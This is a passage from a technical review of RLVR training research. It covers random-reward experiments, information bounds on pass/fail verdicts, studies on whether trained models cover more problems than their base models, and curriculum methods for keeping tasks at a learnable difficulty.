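| Later checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more on average than the earlier one from both sets of attempts. The quality of the attempts cannot explain this difference, because both checkpoints learned from the same correct and incorrect attempts with the same rewards. Quality can still affect how much a checkpoint gains, and the later checkpoint did gain more from its own attempts than from the earlier one's.

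The statistical support is modest. Of the six comparisons the researchers planned in advance, only one remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In that comparison, both checkpoints trained on the earlier checkpoint's attempts, and the later checkpoint's score changed more, up or down. None of the planned tests established that the later checkpoint improved more.

The results also depend heavily on the scoring rule. Some models answered a question and then invented another, and the scoring program could pick up a number from the invented question. When Mao and colleagues counted only the text before the next question, the earlier checkpoint started at 41.5% and the later one at 14.5%, which reverses their original order. The later checkpoint still improved under this rule, to 38% or 39%, while the earlier one got worse.

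In the main experiment, 15 random-reward runs from mid-training ended at 50% or higher under the lenient scoring rule. All 15 fell below 50% under a stricter rule that required the answer on its own line in the requested format, and 11 scored zero. The models were producing more correct numbers that the lenient rule could find, but their arithmetic had not necessarily improved.

Another test suggests that the prompts matter. Mao and colleagues trained the checkpoint taken 50 billion tokens into mid-training on prompts in which random tokens replaced the question. When the prompts kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the test score rose by more than ten points in four of 32 runs and fell by more than ten in 12. The best run reached 68.5%, but the average score fell from 20.5% to 17.5%. When the whole prompt was random, the score did not change by more than ten points in any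 run.

Random rewards can have such large effects because they still change the weights. Swapping heads and tails reverses an update, so the average update from a given set of attempts is zero. But each individual update has a direction, which depends on what the model wrote. Training becomes a kind of random walk through the behaviours the model already tends towards. Some walks lead to a much better score, though further updates can undo the gain. Of the 96 mid-training runs, 35 reached 50% at one of the scheduled tests, but only 15 were still at 50% or above at the end.

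### Choosing the best run

The best of several random-reward runs does contain some information about correctness, because someone had to look at the scores to choose it. Mao and colleagues show how little this can be. Let V be the verifier, C the set of N trained models and K the number of the model with the best score. The chosen model, C_K, depends only on C and K, so the data processing inequality gives

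I(V; C_K | C) ≤ I(V; K | C) ≤ H(K | C) ≤ log₂ N

The last step holds because a choice among N options has at most log₂ N bits of entropy. Picking the best of eight runs therefore adds at most 3 bits.

Those 3 bits can improve the result a lot. Training with random rewards from the checkpoint at 5 billion tokens into mid-training produced eight different models. Their average score was 40.3% and the best scored 77.5%, so choosing the best one gained 37 points over the average.

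The lemma covers only the final choice. Mao and colleagues chose their training settings after an earlier search over 34 configurations, and that choice could have added another 5.1 bits. A developer who uses every model's full score, not just which model won, can also learn more than log₂ N bits.

### What the ceiling limits

The one-bit ceiling still holds, but it limits only how closely training can follow the verifier, not how good the final model is. Even without any verdicts, a long computation can turn information a model already has into a form it can use.

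For arbitrary facts, the limit on information is also a limit on performance. A model cannot calculate the secrets that Tan and colleagues planted in training data. With no other clues, a model would need 660 bits of feedback to learn 100 two-digit secrets of 6.6 bits each. Arithmetic and chess have no such requirement, because their rules determine the answers. Many practical tasks lie in between. For example, a programming task's description may determine how the program should behave, while the hidden tests also check for a file name that nobody could work out from it.

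Accurate verdicts still matter. A learner with limited computing power may need them to discover which of its methods work, and in the OLMo-2 experiments the average gain was 76 points with them and 3.7 without them.

A more decisive experiment would train one checkpoint on ordinary arithmetic problems and on the same problems with arbitrary answers, while varying how much information the verdicts carry. If the software flips each true verdict with probability q, the verdict carries at most 1 − h(q) bits about correctness. That is 1 bit at q = 0, 0.53 bits at q = 0.1, 0.19 bits at q = 0.25 and nothing at q = 0.5.

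On the arbitrary answers, the model could store no more information than the verdicts supply. If the same limit applied to arithmetic, arithmetic gains would shrink in the same way and disappear at q = 0.5. But if training can make existing knowledge usable without feedback, the average arithmetic score would still rise at q = 0.5. The researchers would need many runs and a scoring rule fixed in advance. They would also have to teach the model the answer format first. Otherwise, a higher score could again mean only that the scoring program found more of the model's answers.

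## Whether trained models solve problems the base model could not

If reward only makes solutions a model can already produce more likely, a trained model should lose its advantage once its base model gets enough attempts. Yue and colleagues tested this prediction in 2025 on many pairs of base and trained models. Later researchers have repeated and extended the comparison, and disputed what it measures.

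### Base models catch up with more attempts

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues mainly used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, along with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Another team had trained a version of each with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH, rewarding only correct answers. Yue and colleagues tested each base model and its trained version on six sets of problems, using the same prompts for both. They sampled 128 or 1,024 answers per problem, depending on the set, and allowed up to 16,384 tokens per answer.

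The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then pulled ahead. On Minerva, a set with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. Two models trained with other recipes started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME 2024 but eventually fell behind too. Tests on programming and mathematics with diagrams gave similar results.

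The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 hard competition problems and tested it at intervals. The table gives the model's percentage scores on those problems, on 821 new ones from the same source, and on MATH-500.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
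|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After going through the training set about 29 times, at 128 problems per step, the model was four times as likely to solve a training problem in a single attempt. But it could solve fewer of those problems within 256 attempts than before.

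This is partly because the model made only eight attempts at a problem in each group. If it passes a problem 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups contain a pass, but pass@256 for that problem is already 92%. So most of the passes it learns from are on problems that already count as solved under pass@256, and getting better at those cannot raise coverage. The model almost never passes harder problems, so its pass rates on them depend on side effects of training on the others.

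The base model did not always lead. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, and the models trained with all six beat the base model on MATH-500 at k = 256, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. In the longer training run, the base model led only after 150 steps. Their evidence that trained models rarely cover more problems than the base model is therefore stronger than their evidence that trained models always cover fewer.

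### Whether the base model could already write the reasoning

On AIME 2024, the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

To see whether the trained model's reasoning was also familiar to the base model, Yue and colleagues measured perplexity. For an answer y of T tokens to a problem x, this is

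exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁))

A perplexity of 4 means that, on average, each token was about as hard for the model to predict as a choice among four equally likely options. The researchers picked two AIME 2024 problems at random and had the base model and the trained model each generate 16 answers per problem. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's answers matched the lower end of the range for its own answers. They concluded that the trained model's reasoning paths were already present in the base model.

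Two problems are a small sample, and an average over tokens can hide the choices that matter. Suppose a 1,000-token answer depends on five tokens, each of which has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the base model. Together they raise the answer's perplexity by only about 3.5%, but the base model would produce all five only once in 10¹⁵ attempts. So a trained model's answer can have low perplexity under the base model even if the base model would not have found the solution.

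The researchers also read some of the solutions to check whether the base model had reached right answers through wrong reasoning. On GSM8K, they looked at 25 problems for each model that it solved in some attempts but fewer than 5%. The base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model to 23. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the base model could sometimes answer without any working. Among the hardest of the rest, the base model had valid reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. The base model was clearly doing more than guessing, but these samples are too small to compare the two models.

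Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every k. This fits the idea that worked solutions can teach a model reasoning it would never have sampled. But DeepSeek-R1 was itself trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, so some of what it passed on may have come from RLVR on a much larger model.

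### Problems gained and lost

Wu and colleagues checked which problems each model could solve when given far more attempts. They allowed up to 8,192 attempts at each mathematics problem, 16,384 at each puzzle from a collection called Reasoning Gym, and 2,048 at other tasks.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Only by trained model | Only by base model | By neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
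| Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Every trained model lost more problems than it gained relative to its base model. Some of these changes must be luck, because when a problem has a very low pass rate, one model can happen to solve it while the other doesn't. But luck alone would produce as many gains as losses on average, so the fact that losses consistently outnumbered gains is good evidence that coverage shrank slightly.

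The counts look less one-sided as a measure of whether training can ever enable a model to solve new problems, because the base models had already solved most of the problems. That left many more problems to lose than to gain. Nemotron-7B lost 2% of the problems its base model could solve and gained 4.4% of those it could not. ProRL-1.5B-v2 lost 6.8% and gained 5.7%.

Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one set of problems in two ways, using either SFT on worked solutions or DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They tested the models on six other sets of problems, with 256 attempts at each problem. The SFT model solved 101 problems that the base model did not, and failed on 50 that the base model solved. For the DAPO model, the numbers were 48 and 112. This supports the contrast with distillation, since the base model and the training problems were the same.

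### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

A program that guessed AIME answers at random from the 1,000 possibilities would have a 64% chance of getting any given problem right within 1,024 attempts. A base model that makes varied mistakes can therefore score well over many attempts partly by luck, while a trained model that keeps giving the same wrong answer doesn't benefit from this luck.

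*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter measure than pass@k, called CoT-Pass@K. It counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the model's written working, are correct. The calculation is otherwise the same.

The researchers had an 8-billion-parameter language model check each solution several times. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with DAPO. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one and sometimes overtook it, as in the earlier study. But under the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts.

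Random mistakes by the judge are unlikely to have created this gap. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 5% of flawed solutions, and the base model reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning 20 times. There is a 64% chance that the judge accepts at least one of those solutions, so this kind of error makes the base model look better. A systematic bias, such as one toward the trained model's longer and tidier working, would be more serious. Wen and colleagues read some of the disputed solutions and agreed with the rejections.

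The finding still held on some benchmarks under the stricter measure. The trained and base models differed little on the easier sets MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model could eventually reason its way to most answers, and training brought no improvement on Minerva. Minerva's answers are hard to guess, so luck is unlikely to explain the base model's 9% lead there. Wen and colleagues suggest that the training problems, which all had whole-number answers, were too different from Minerva's.

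Yue and colleagues answer the objection about guessing with results from programming, where a lucky guess almost never passes a full set of tests and base models still did better at large k. But Wen and colleagues found that two models trained from a distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model kept a lead over it at large k on LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated set of programming contest problems. One of the two, Skywork-OR1, lost more problems than it gained in the counts by Wu and colleagues. The same kind of training can evidently widen coverage on contest programming while narrowing it on a broader mix of tasks.

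### Longer and more varied training

Another reply is that most experiments stop too early. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues argued that earlier runs had often covered a single subject, such as mathematics, and ended before the model had explored much. Their method trains for longer on more varied tasks. It keeps a KL penalty but resets the reference model from time to time, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero. According to *awesome RLVR boundary*, a reading list on the subject, ProRL extended what the model could solve on some Reasoning Gym puzzles where the base model did badly.

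ProRL changes the training and the choice of tasks but keeps the same measure. Wu and colleagues tested its models in a paper that shares four authors with the ProRL paper. They confirmed gains on a few kinds of puzzle, but overall the models gained 48 problems and lost 175. On AIME 2024, with 8,192 attempts, the base model reached 93.3% and ProRL reached 83.3%. Longer and more varied training can therefore widen coverage on particular tasks without reversing the overall loss.

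Wu and colleagues add that some of the new successes came from learning the required answer format. In BoxNet, for example, the model has to plan how to move coloured boxes to their targets and write the plan as structured data. A base model may produce a workable plan but fail the task because the plan is in the wrong format.

### Gains and losses from the same training

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that coverage rose in some cases and fell in others within one experiment. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems. Each run lasted 200 steps, and each step used 512 problems with 16 attempts per problem, for a total of about 1.6 million attempts. The table shows percentage scores before and after training, based on 1,024 attempts at each test problem.

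| Task | Qwen, pass@1 | Qwen, pass@1024 | Gemma, pass@1 | Gemma, pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 73.0 → 87.1 | 97.8 → 96.6 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 94.8 → 94.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 | 24.4 → 27.8 | 80.0 → 76.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 | 18.1 → 20.5 | 66.7 → 60.0 |
| CodeContests | 19.7 → 25.8 | 63.1 → 63.7 | 23.3 → 21.2 | 55.7 → 54.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 36.7 → 46.0 | 100.0 → 97.5 | 39.0 → 38.6 | 97.0 → 97.5 |
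| BoxNet | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 | 9.1 → 7.3 | 16.0 → 30.0 |

Coverage fell on most of the mathematics sets, as Yue and colleagues would predict, but rose sharply on BoxNet, although neither model had trained on it. Gemma gained 14 BoxNet problems and lost none. If gains and losses were equally likely, a result that lopsided would occur about once in 8,000 trials. On one BoxNet problem, Gemma succeeded in none of 1,024 attempts before training and 749 after. Formatting cannot explain every gain, because in one pair of answers that Cheng and colleagues compared, both plans were in the correct format but the base model's plan delivered only one of three boxes.

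Coverage can also rise while average success falls. After training, Gemma solved more BoxNet problems at least once, but its pass@1 fell because it lost 2,819 correct answers on problems it could already solve and gained only 1,011 on the newly solved ones.

Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training mix raised its BoxNet coverage further, to 67%, but lowered its coverage on CodeContests, another set of programming problems, to 60.5%. The model lost 22 CodeContests problems and gained 12. One of the lost problems asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a long list of numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts (37%), in at least one case by sorting the list first. After training, all 1,024 programs were too slow, a drop too large to be a sampling accident.

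The AIME changes are much less certain, and a statistical test can't distinguish either from chance (p = 0.5 for each year). Qwen's drop on AIME 2024 comes from two problems, one of which the base model had solved three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once. On AIME 2025, Qwen gained two problems, solving one 24 times and the other once.

### Shifting preferences among strategies

To see how mathematics training changed Qwen's solutions, Cheng and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions, excluding BoxNet, before training and 16 after. A language model described the main strategy in each answer and grouped the answers that shared one. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers, counting both right and wrong ones, used a strategy that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to that question.

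Some approaches that seem new after training would also appear if the base model wrote more answers. Suppose it uses one approach 80% of the time and four others 5% of the time each. A set of 16 answers has a 44% chance of missing any particular one of the rarer approaches, so about 9% of the base model's further answers would use an approach absent from the first 16. Individual cases can be more convincing. On one programming question, all 16 base answers compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used a binary search. Training changed which approach the model preferred, but the base model might still have used binary search in, say, one answer in 50.

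Cheng and colleagues explain both the gains and the losses with a model that makes two choices. It picks a strategy z from a fixed list and then writes the rest of the answer, y:

π(z, y | x) = π(z | x) × π(y | x, z)

Training on one problem affects another to the extent that the two share features. Let c(x′, xᵢ) measure this overlap between a new problem x′ and a training problem xᵢ. If the training problems do not overlap with one another, the chance of choosing strategy z on the new problem after training for time t is proportional to

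π₀(z | x′) × Πᵢ [πₜ(z | xᵢ) / π₀(z | xᵢ)]^c(x′, xᵢ)

This starts from the base model's preference for a strategy, π₀, and multiplies it by how much training has raised or lowered that strategy on each training problem, weighting similar problems more heavily. As the KL penalty shrinks towards zero, training that runs to completion keeps only the strategies with the most support from the training problems, in their original proportions. The result resembles the filtered model, except that the surviving strategies depend on the training problems and may not be the ones that solve the new problem.

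Suppose the base model tries strategy A on a new problem 90% of the time, B 9.9% and C 0.1%, and only C works. The model's pass@256 on this problem is 23%. If the training problems reward B and C equally but not A, A disappears, C's share rises to 1%, and pass@256 rises to 92%. If they reward A and B but not C, C disappears and the model can no longer solve the problem. Training can therefore raise or lower pass@256 without teaching the model a new strategy.

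Across a set of problems, pass@N depends mostly on those with pass rates near 1/N. Cheng and colleagues prove conditions under which pass@N must rise or fall, assuming that the model always carries out a valid strategy correctly. For example, if a fifth of the problems start with pass rates below 0.024%, and at most 5% of all problems are below 0.29% after training, pass@1024 must rise by more than five percentage points. Pass@N falls if training removes every valid strategy for enough of the problems that the base model could solve.

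The account fits the mixed results and explains why the same training can affect two models differently. After training on mathematics, Qwen improved on a planning test and got worse at a tool-use test, while Gemma did the reverse. But not every change looks like a choice of strategy. In one tool-use example, Qwen made the correct call, then lost the point because it invented further steps and repeated the call.

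The theory also assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it cannot test whether training creates new ones, but it shows that coverage can widen without them. Under the same assumptions, average scores follow an S-shaped curve as training computation grows, which over a limited range looks like steady improvement with each doubling. When the researchers extended their Qwen runs from 200 to 350 steps, the run with mathematics and programming levelled off on average, while the mathematics-only run stayed closer to the steady trend. The researchers caution that the fitted curves do not establish a long-run ceiling.

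### A small share of the tokens

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined where in each answer the gain from training arises. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. They then generated answers using both the base and trained models. Whenever the models' most likely next tokens differed, they used the trained model's token. Otherwise, they sampled from the base model.

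Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, but the combination scored 18.4%, achieving 90.5% of the gain. The paper's subtitle refers to these tokens as "a few decisions", but the successful answers that the researchers examined had about 240 replacements each. Most changed ordinary wording, and many probably made no difference.

Further tests narrowed down what mattered:

| Method | Pass@1 on 120 AIME problems |
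|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to start with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same start, with the base model's own top choice at each disagreement | 14.7% |
| The trained model's choice at each disagreement | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |
| Base model, made to write "Wait" at fixed points | 4.5% |

The trained model nearly always opened with "Alright", and making the base model open with the same word recovered 35% of the gain. At least that part of the gain required no new mathematical ability. The benefit depended on choosing the right token in the right place. Always choosing the base model's most likely token added little, and inserting "Wait" by rule, to imitate how the trained model checks its work, made the results much worse.

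Zhang and colleagues also tried to reproduce the gain by sharpening the base model, which means giving more weight to whole answers that are already likely. This brought no consistent benefit on AIME. The result counts against the idea that RLVR only makes a model's likely answers more likely. It doesn't count against reweighting in general, because the filtered model gives more weight to correct answers, including ones that are unlikely under the base model.

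With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% of problems, the trained model 61.4%, and the combination of the two 67.5%. The combination's lead over the trained model was statistically significant, but its lead over the base model fell just short of significance. The trained model's choices can therefore help on problems it does not solve alone, so the share it solves alone understates what training added. The comparison somewhat favours the combination, because it runs both models for every token. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that training created reasoning paths unavailable to the base model.

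### What pass@k can establish

Some of the most popular tests leave almost no room for improvement. In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that existing base models solve nearly every problem in MATH-500 and AIME 2024 within 1,024 attempts. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the base Qwen model already solved 489 of the 500 problems in MATH-500, so training could add at most 11. Cheng and colleagues take their result as a sign that current training mostly sharpens existing solutions, but a test with so few unsolved problems could hardly show that training produces new ones.

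Multiple-choice tests are a worse measure of which problems a model can solve. GPQA-Diamond asks science questions with four options, so random guessing would solve 99% of them within 16 attempts. Qwen solved 91% within 16 attempts before training and 84% after. Both scores are below chance, even though Qwen beat chance on single attempts, because it often repeated the same wrong choice. The drop after training therefore reflects more consistent mistakes, not necessarily a loss of scientific ability.

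The result can also depend on k, the number of attempts per problem. On AIME 2024, the trained Qwen model led the base model by three points at 256 attempts but trailed it by nearly seven at 1,024. With unlimited attempts, every language model would solve every problem that has an answer short enough to write, since each token has some probability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that 128 or 1,024 attempts is realistic. That is reasonable for someone who can easily check many answers, but coverage then measures what a model can solve in a given number of attempts, not a fixed limit on its abilities.

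A small number of failures also cannot show that an ability is absent. If a model fails n independent attempts in a row, the upper limit on its pass rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n when n is large. The limit is 17% after 16 attempts and 0.29% after 1,024. Gemma's jump to 749 successes on one BoxNet problem therefore means that its pass rate rose at least 250-fold, but the base model's pass rate could have been one in 1,000 or one in a billion. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3 million failures in a row on that problem.

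Most published comparisons also use small open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In a conference talk, Yue and colleagues reported that their conclusion held in a preliminary test of Magistral Medium, which was close to the leading reasoning models of mid-2025. They limited their summary to RLVR as the open-source community then practised it. A larger model might combine its skills more readily, and a longer run on more varied tasks gives it more chances to do so. But a larger base model solves more problems before training, which would make any improvement even harder to detect with the same tests.

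## Whether a system can keep its tasks at a difficulty it learns from

Pass/fail verdicts carry the most information when the model passes about half the time, so a model learns less and less from a fixed set of tasks as it improves. To keep learning, it needs a curriculum, meaning tasks ordered or selected so that their difficulty suits its current ability. People can write harder tasks for it, but a system that improves itself with little human input would have to find or invent them.

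Repeated rounds also change the argument about reweighting, because each round reweights the current model, not the base model. Practice on easy tasks can enable the model to solve hard ones occasionally, so a later round can reward successes that the base model would almost never have produced.

### A task with twenty steps

If a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it completes the whole task about once in a million attempts (2⁻²⁰). If the verifier checks only the final result, each verdict carries about 0.00002 bits of information on average.

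Now suppose the verifier checks every step, and the model can retry a failed step without redoing the earlier ones. Each of the 20 steps takes two attempts on average, so the model writes about 40 steps in total, compared with 21 million when the verifier checks only the end.

If each step is a choice between two options, the full answer contains 20 bits. The final check provides only 0.00002 bits per verdict, so it takes roughly a million verdicts to supply that much information. The staged checks provide a full bit each, so a learner that switched to the other option after every failure would need only 20 of them.

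The model can also practise on easier tasks that use the same steps. The table shows how the pass rate on longer tasks rises as the model gets better at single steps, assuming errors at different steps are independent.

| Chance of getting each step right | Pass rate, 5 steps | Pass rate, 10 steps | Pass rate, 20 steps | Task length with a pass rate near 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 1 step |
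| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1.2% | 3 steps |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 14 steps |

The most informative length grows as the model improves, and the 20-step task comes within reach without any checks on its intermediate steps.

Engineers can divide a programming task into stages by writing a separate test for each part of the program. A worked solution also provides stages, because the model can start near the end of it and then from earlier and earlier points. Some tasks have stages built in, such as adding up 1,000 numbers, where a program that can check the final sum can also check the running total after the first 50. An ordinary answer key provides no stages because it contains only the final answer. Lean can check an intermediate result, but someone has to propose it first.

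### What a helper task is worth

Yueksel's *Verification with Transfer* (2026) calculates how much related tasks can reduce the number of checks a learner needs. Suppose an answer is k bits long, all answers are equally likely, and the verifier accepts or rejects only whole answers. A learner that checks n answers and then submits another unchecked can cover n + 1 possibilities. To be certain of success, it therefore needs 2ᵏ − 1 checks, or 1,048,575 for a 20-bit answer.

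A helper task is useful if its answer rules out many answers to the main task at once. Each well-chosen bit halves the number of possibilities, so ten of them reduce the number of checks from about a million to 1,023. But some bits from helper tasks are wasted. Suppose the learner wants to know bit a. One helper task reveals whether a equals an unrelated bit c, and another reveals c. The learner has to do both tasks to get one useful bit.

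Yueksel also proves that a learner with fixed limits on the number of helper tasks and checks loses nothing by doing all the helper tasks first, as a curriculum does. The result requires an exact verifier and a fixed set of helper tasks. Mixing helper tasks with checks can still reduce the average number of helper tasks, and it can reduce errors when the verifier is noisy.

A network can have enough information to learn a task and still fail to use it. In Yueksel's experiments, a small transformer with a fixed training budget used all the information from the helper tasks when the hidden state had 5 dimensions, but none of it when the state had 11.

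### Choosing among existing tasks

The simplest kind of automatic curriculum, or autocurriculum, uses the model's own failures to choose from an existing set of prompts. Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I*, prove how much computation this can save. Their main result for RLVR assumes that:

- each prompt has one correct answer, and the verifier never makes a mistake
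- the possible models are deterministic, and at least one of them gets every prompt right
- the base model writes the correct reasoning with a probability of at least 1/C on every prompt.

Let d measure the complexity of the set of possible models, and let ε be the target error rate. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the number of attempts needed is

without a curriculum: dC/ε

with an autocurriculum: dC + d/ε

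If d = 100, C = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, this is 10 million attempts without a curriculum and 110,000 with one.

The saving comes from boosting, a classical method for combining weak models into a strong one. The software trains a first model to about 75% accuracy, then trains further models on samples that favour prompts the earlier ones got wrong. The final answer is the most common answer among all the models. Finding a correct answer with the base model takes about C attempts per prompt. With boosting, the software needs to run this search for only about d prompts per model, and it chooses those prompts using checks that take much less compute.

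The base model must still cover every prompt. If C is a million, the first term alone is 100 million attempts in this example. Rajaraman and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not work on prompts the base model cannot cover. The autocurriculum therefore lets training use fewer attempts but does not overcome the base model barrier.

### Splitting long tasks into short ones

The sequel, *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026), gets further by letting the learner create shorter tasks. It studies tasks in which a model has to track a changing state through T steps. Each step uses the same rule to combine the current state with the next input, as when keeping a running total on a 12-hour clock. Any stretch of a long task is therefore a complete short task of the same kind.

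Suppose the base model can often handle a block of B steps but almost never the full task. In a procedure called GuessAndCheck, the model guesses the state at the end of the first block until the verifier accepts a guess. It then starts the second block from that state, and so on. If the model guesses the end of a block correctly once in C₁ attempts, this takes about

(T/B) × C₁

checks per task. The 20-step example has T = 20, B = 1 and C₁ = 2, which gives 40.

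The software then trains a model on the blocks and runs it repeatedly, using each result as the start of the next block. Errors accumulate, so to keep the error rate on 20 blocks below 25%, the model can get at most 1.25% of blocks wrong. Boosting provides this accuracy. The total number of verifier calls is about

d/ε + (T/B) × dC₁ + dC₂

where 1/C₂ is the base model's chance of getting all the working in a block right. The formula depends on how well the base model handles a block, not on its tiny chance of completing the whole task. This is a real extension of coverage, and it uses only pass/fail verdicts.

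This approach, however, needs a verifier that can check the state after every block, so whoever builds the verifier has already divided the task into stages. The state must also contain everything needed to continue. A large software project may not divide this way, because a late step may depend on a small decision made much earlier.

### A curriculum with help from a teacher

Most mathematics problems do not come with intermediate checks. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, instead used solutions written by a teacher model. They ran three rounds of training on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each round had three stages:

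1. The model made 256 attempts at each problem in an existing set, repeated with three random seeds, to measure how hard each problem was for it.
2. The teacher wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 problems that the model rarely or never solved, and the model trained on them with SFT.
3. The model trained with GRPO on problems in a chosen range of difficulty.

Curriculum training raised average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model's results separately, the base models failed to solve 538 test problems within 256 attempts. The curriculum models solved 226 of these and lost 38 that the base models had solved. In the much larger comparison by Wu and colleagues, trained models lost more problems than they gained.

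The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the curriculum, because Cai and colleagues report no run without the teacher. Each model received only 60 to 103 teacher solutions, but SFT on worked solutions can extend coverage without a curriculum. On Qwen3-8B, ordinary RLVR had a higher pass@256 than the curriculum on two of the three tests.

Some starting scores also look too low. Qwen3-8B solved only 20% of MATH-500 problems on a single attempt, while Cheng and colleagues measured 73% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. If the models often ran out of space or used the wrong answer format, training may have raised scores partly by fixing that. The counts of unsolved problems are uncertain too. The paper lists 86 for one model, but that model's pass@256 scores imply 53.

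This table shows progress from round to round as the number of training problems, out of 1,948, that each model failed to solve within 256 attempts.

| Model | Before training | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 113 | 41 | 43 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61 | 49 | 46 | 51 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88 | 71 | 58 | 48 |

Only Qwen3-8B kept improving by this measure. The two Qwen2.5 models made most of their progress in the first round, even though the teacher wrote new solutions for later rounds.

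### Learning to combine skills

A curriculum of increasingly long tasks works only if practice on short combinations carries over to long ones. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, using 25 invented functions that transform text strings. The functions had meaningless names, such as func_16, so the model could not guess what they did or recall them from pretraining.

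Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned all 25 functions separately through SFT. The researchers showed it the functions' definitions while it generated example solutions, then removed the definitions from the training prompts. The model then trained on combinations of some of the functions, with only a pass/fail reward, and was tested on combinations of the others. A Level 2 problem applies one function to the output of another, a Level 3 problem uses three, and so on.

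Reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% at Level 2 and near zero at Level 3. Reinforcement learning on Level 2 problems raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% at Level 3 and from 1% to 15% at Level 4, with some gain even at Level 5. To check whether the problems alone explained this, Yuan and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the same Level 2 problems, using repeated supervised fine-tuning on its own correct answers. That copy reached only 15% at Level 2 and never more than 2.6% at Level 3.

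A verdict on a Level 4 problem carries 0.08 bits at a pass rate of 1% and 0.61 bits at 15%. Practice on pairs had therefore made four-function problems useful for training, as earlier tasks in a curriculum should.

Accuracy still fell quickly with depth. The model trained with reinforcement learning scored 64% at Level 2, which corresponds to 80% per function if errors are independent. At that rate, it would score 51% at Level 3 and 41% at Level 4, but its measured scores were well below these.

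The skill also transferred to Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basic Countdown skills separately, but had practised combining only string functions, scored 35% on Level 3 Countdown problems.

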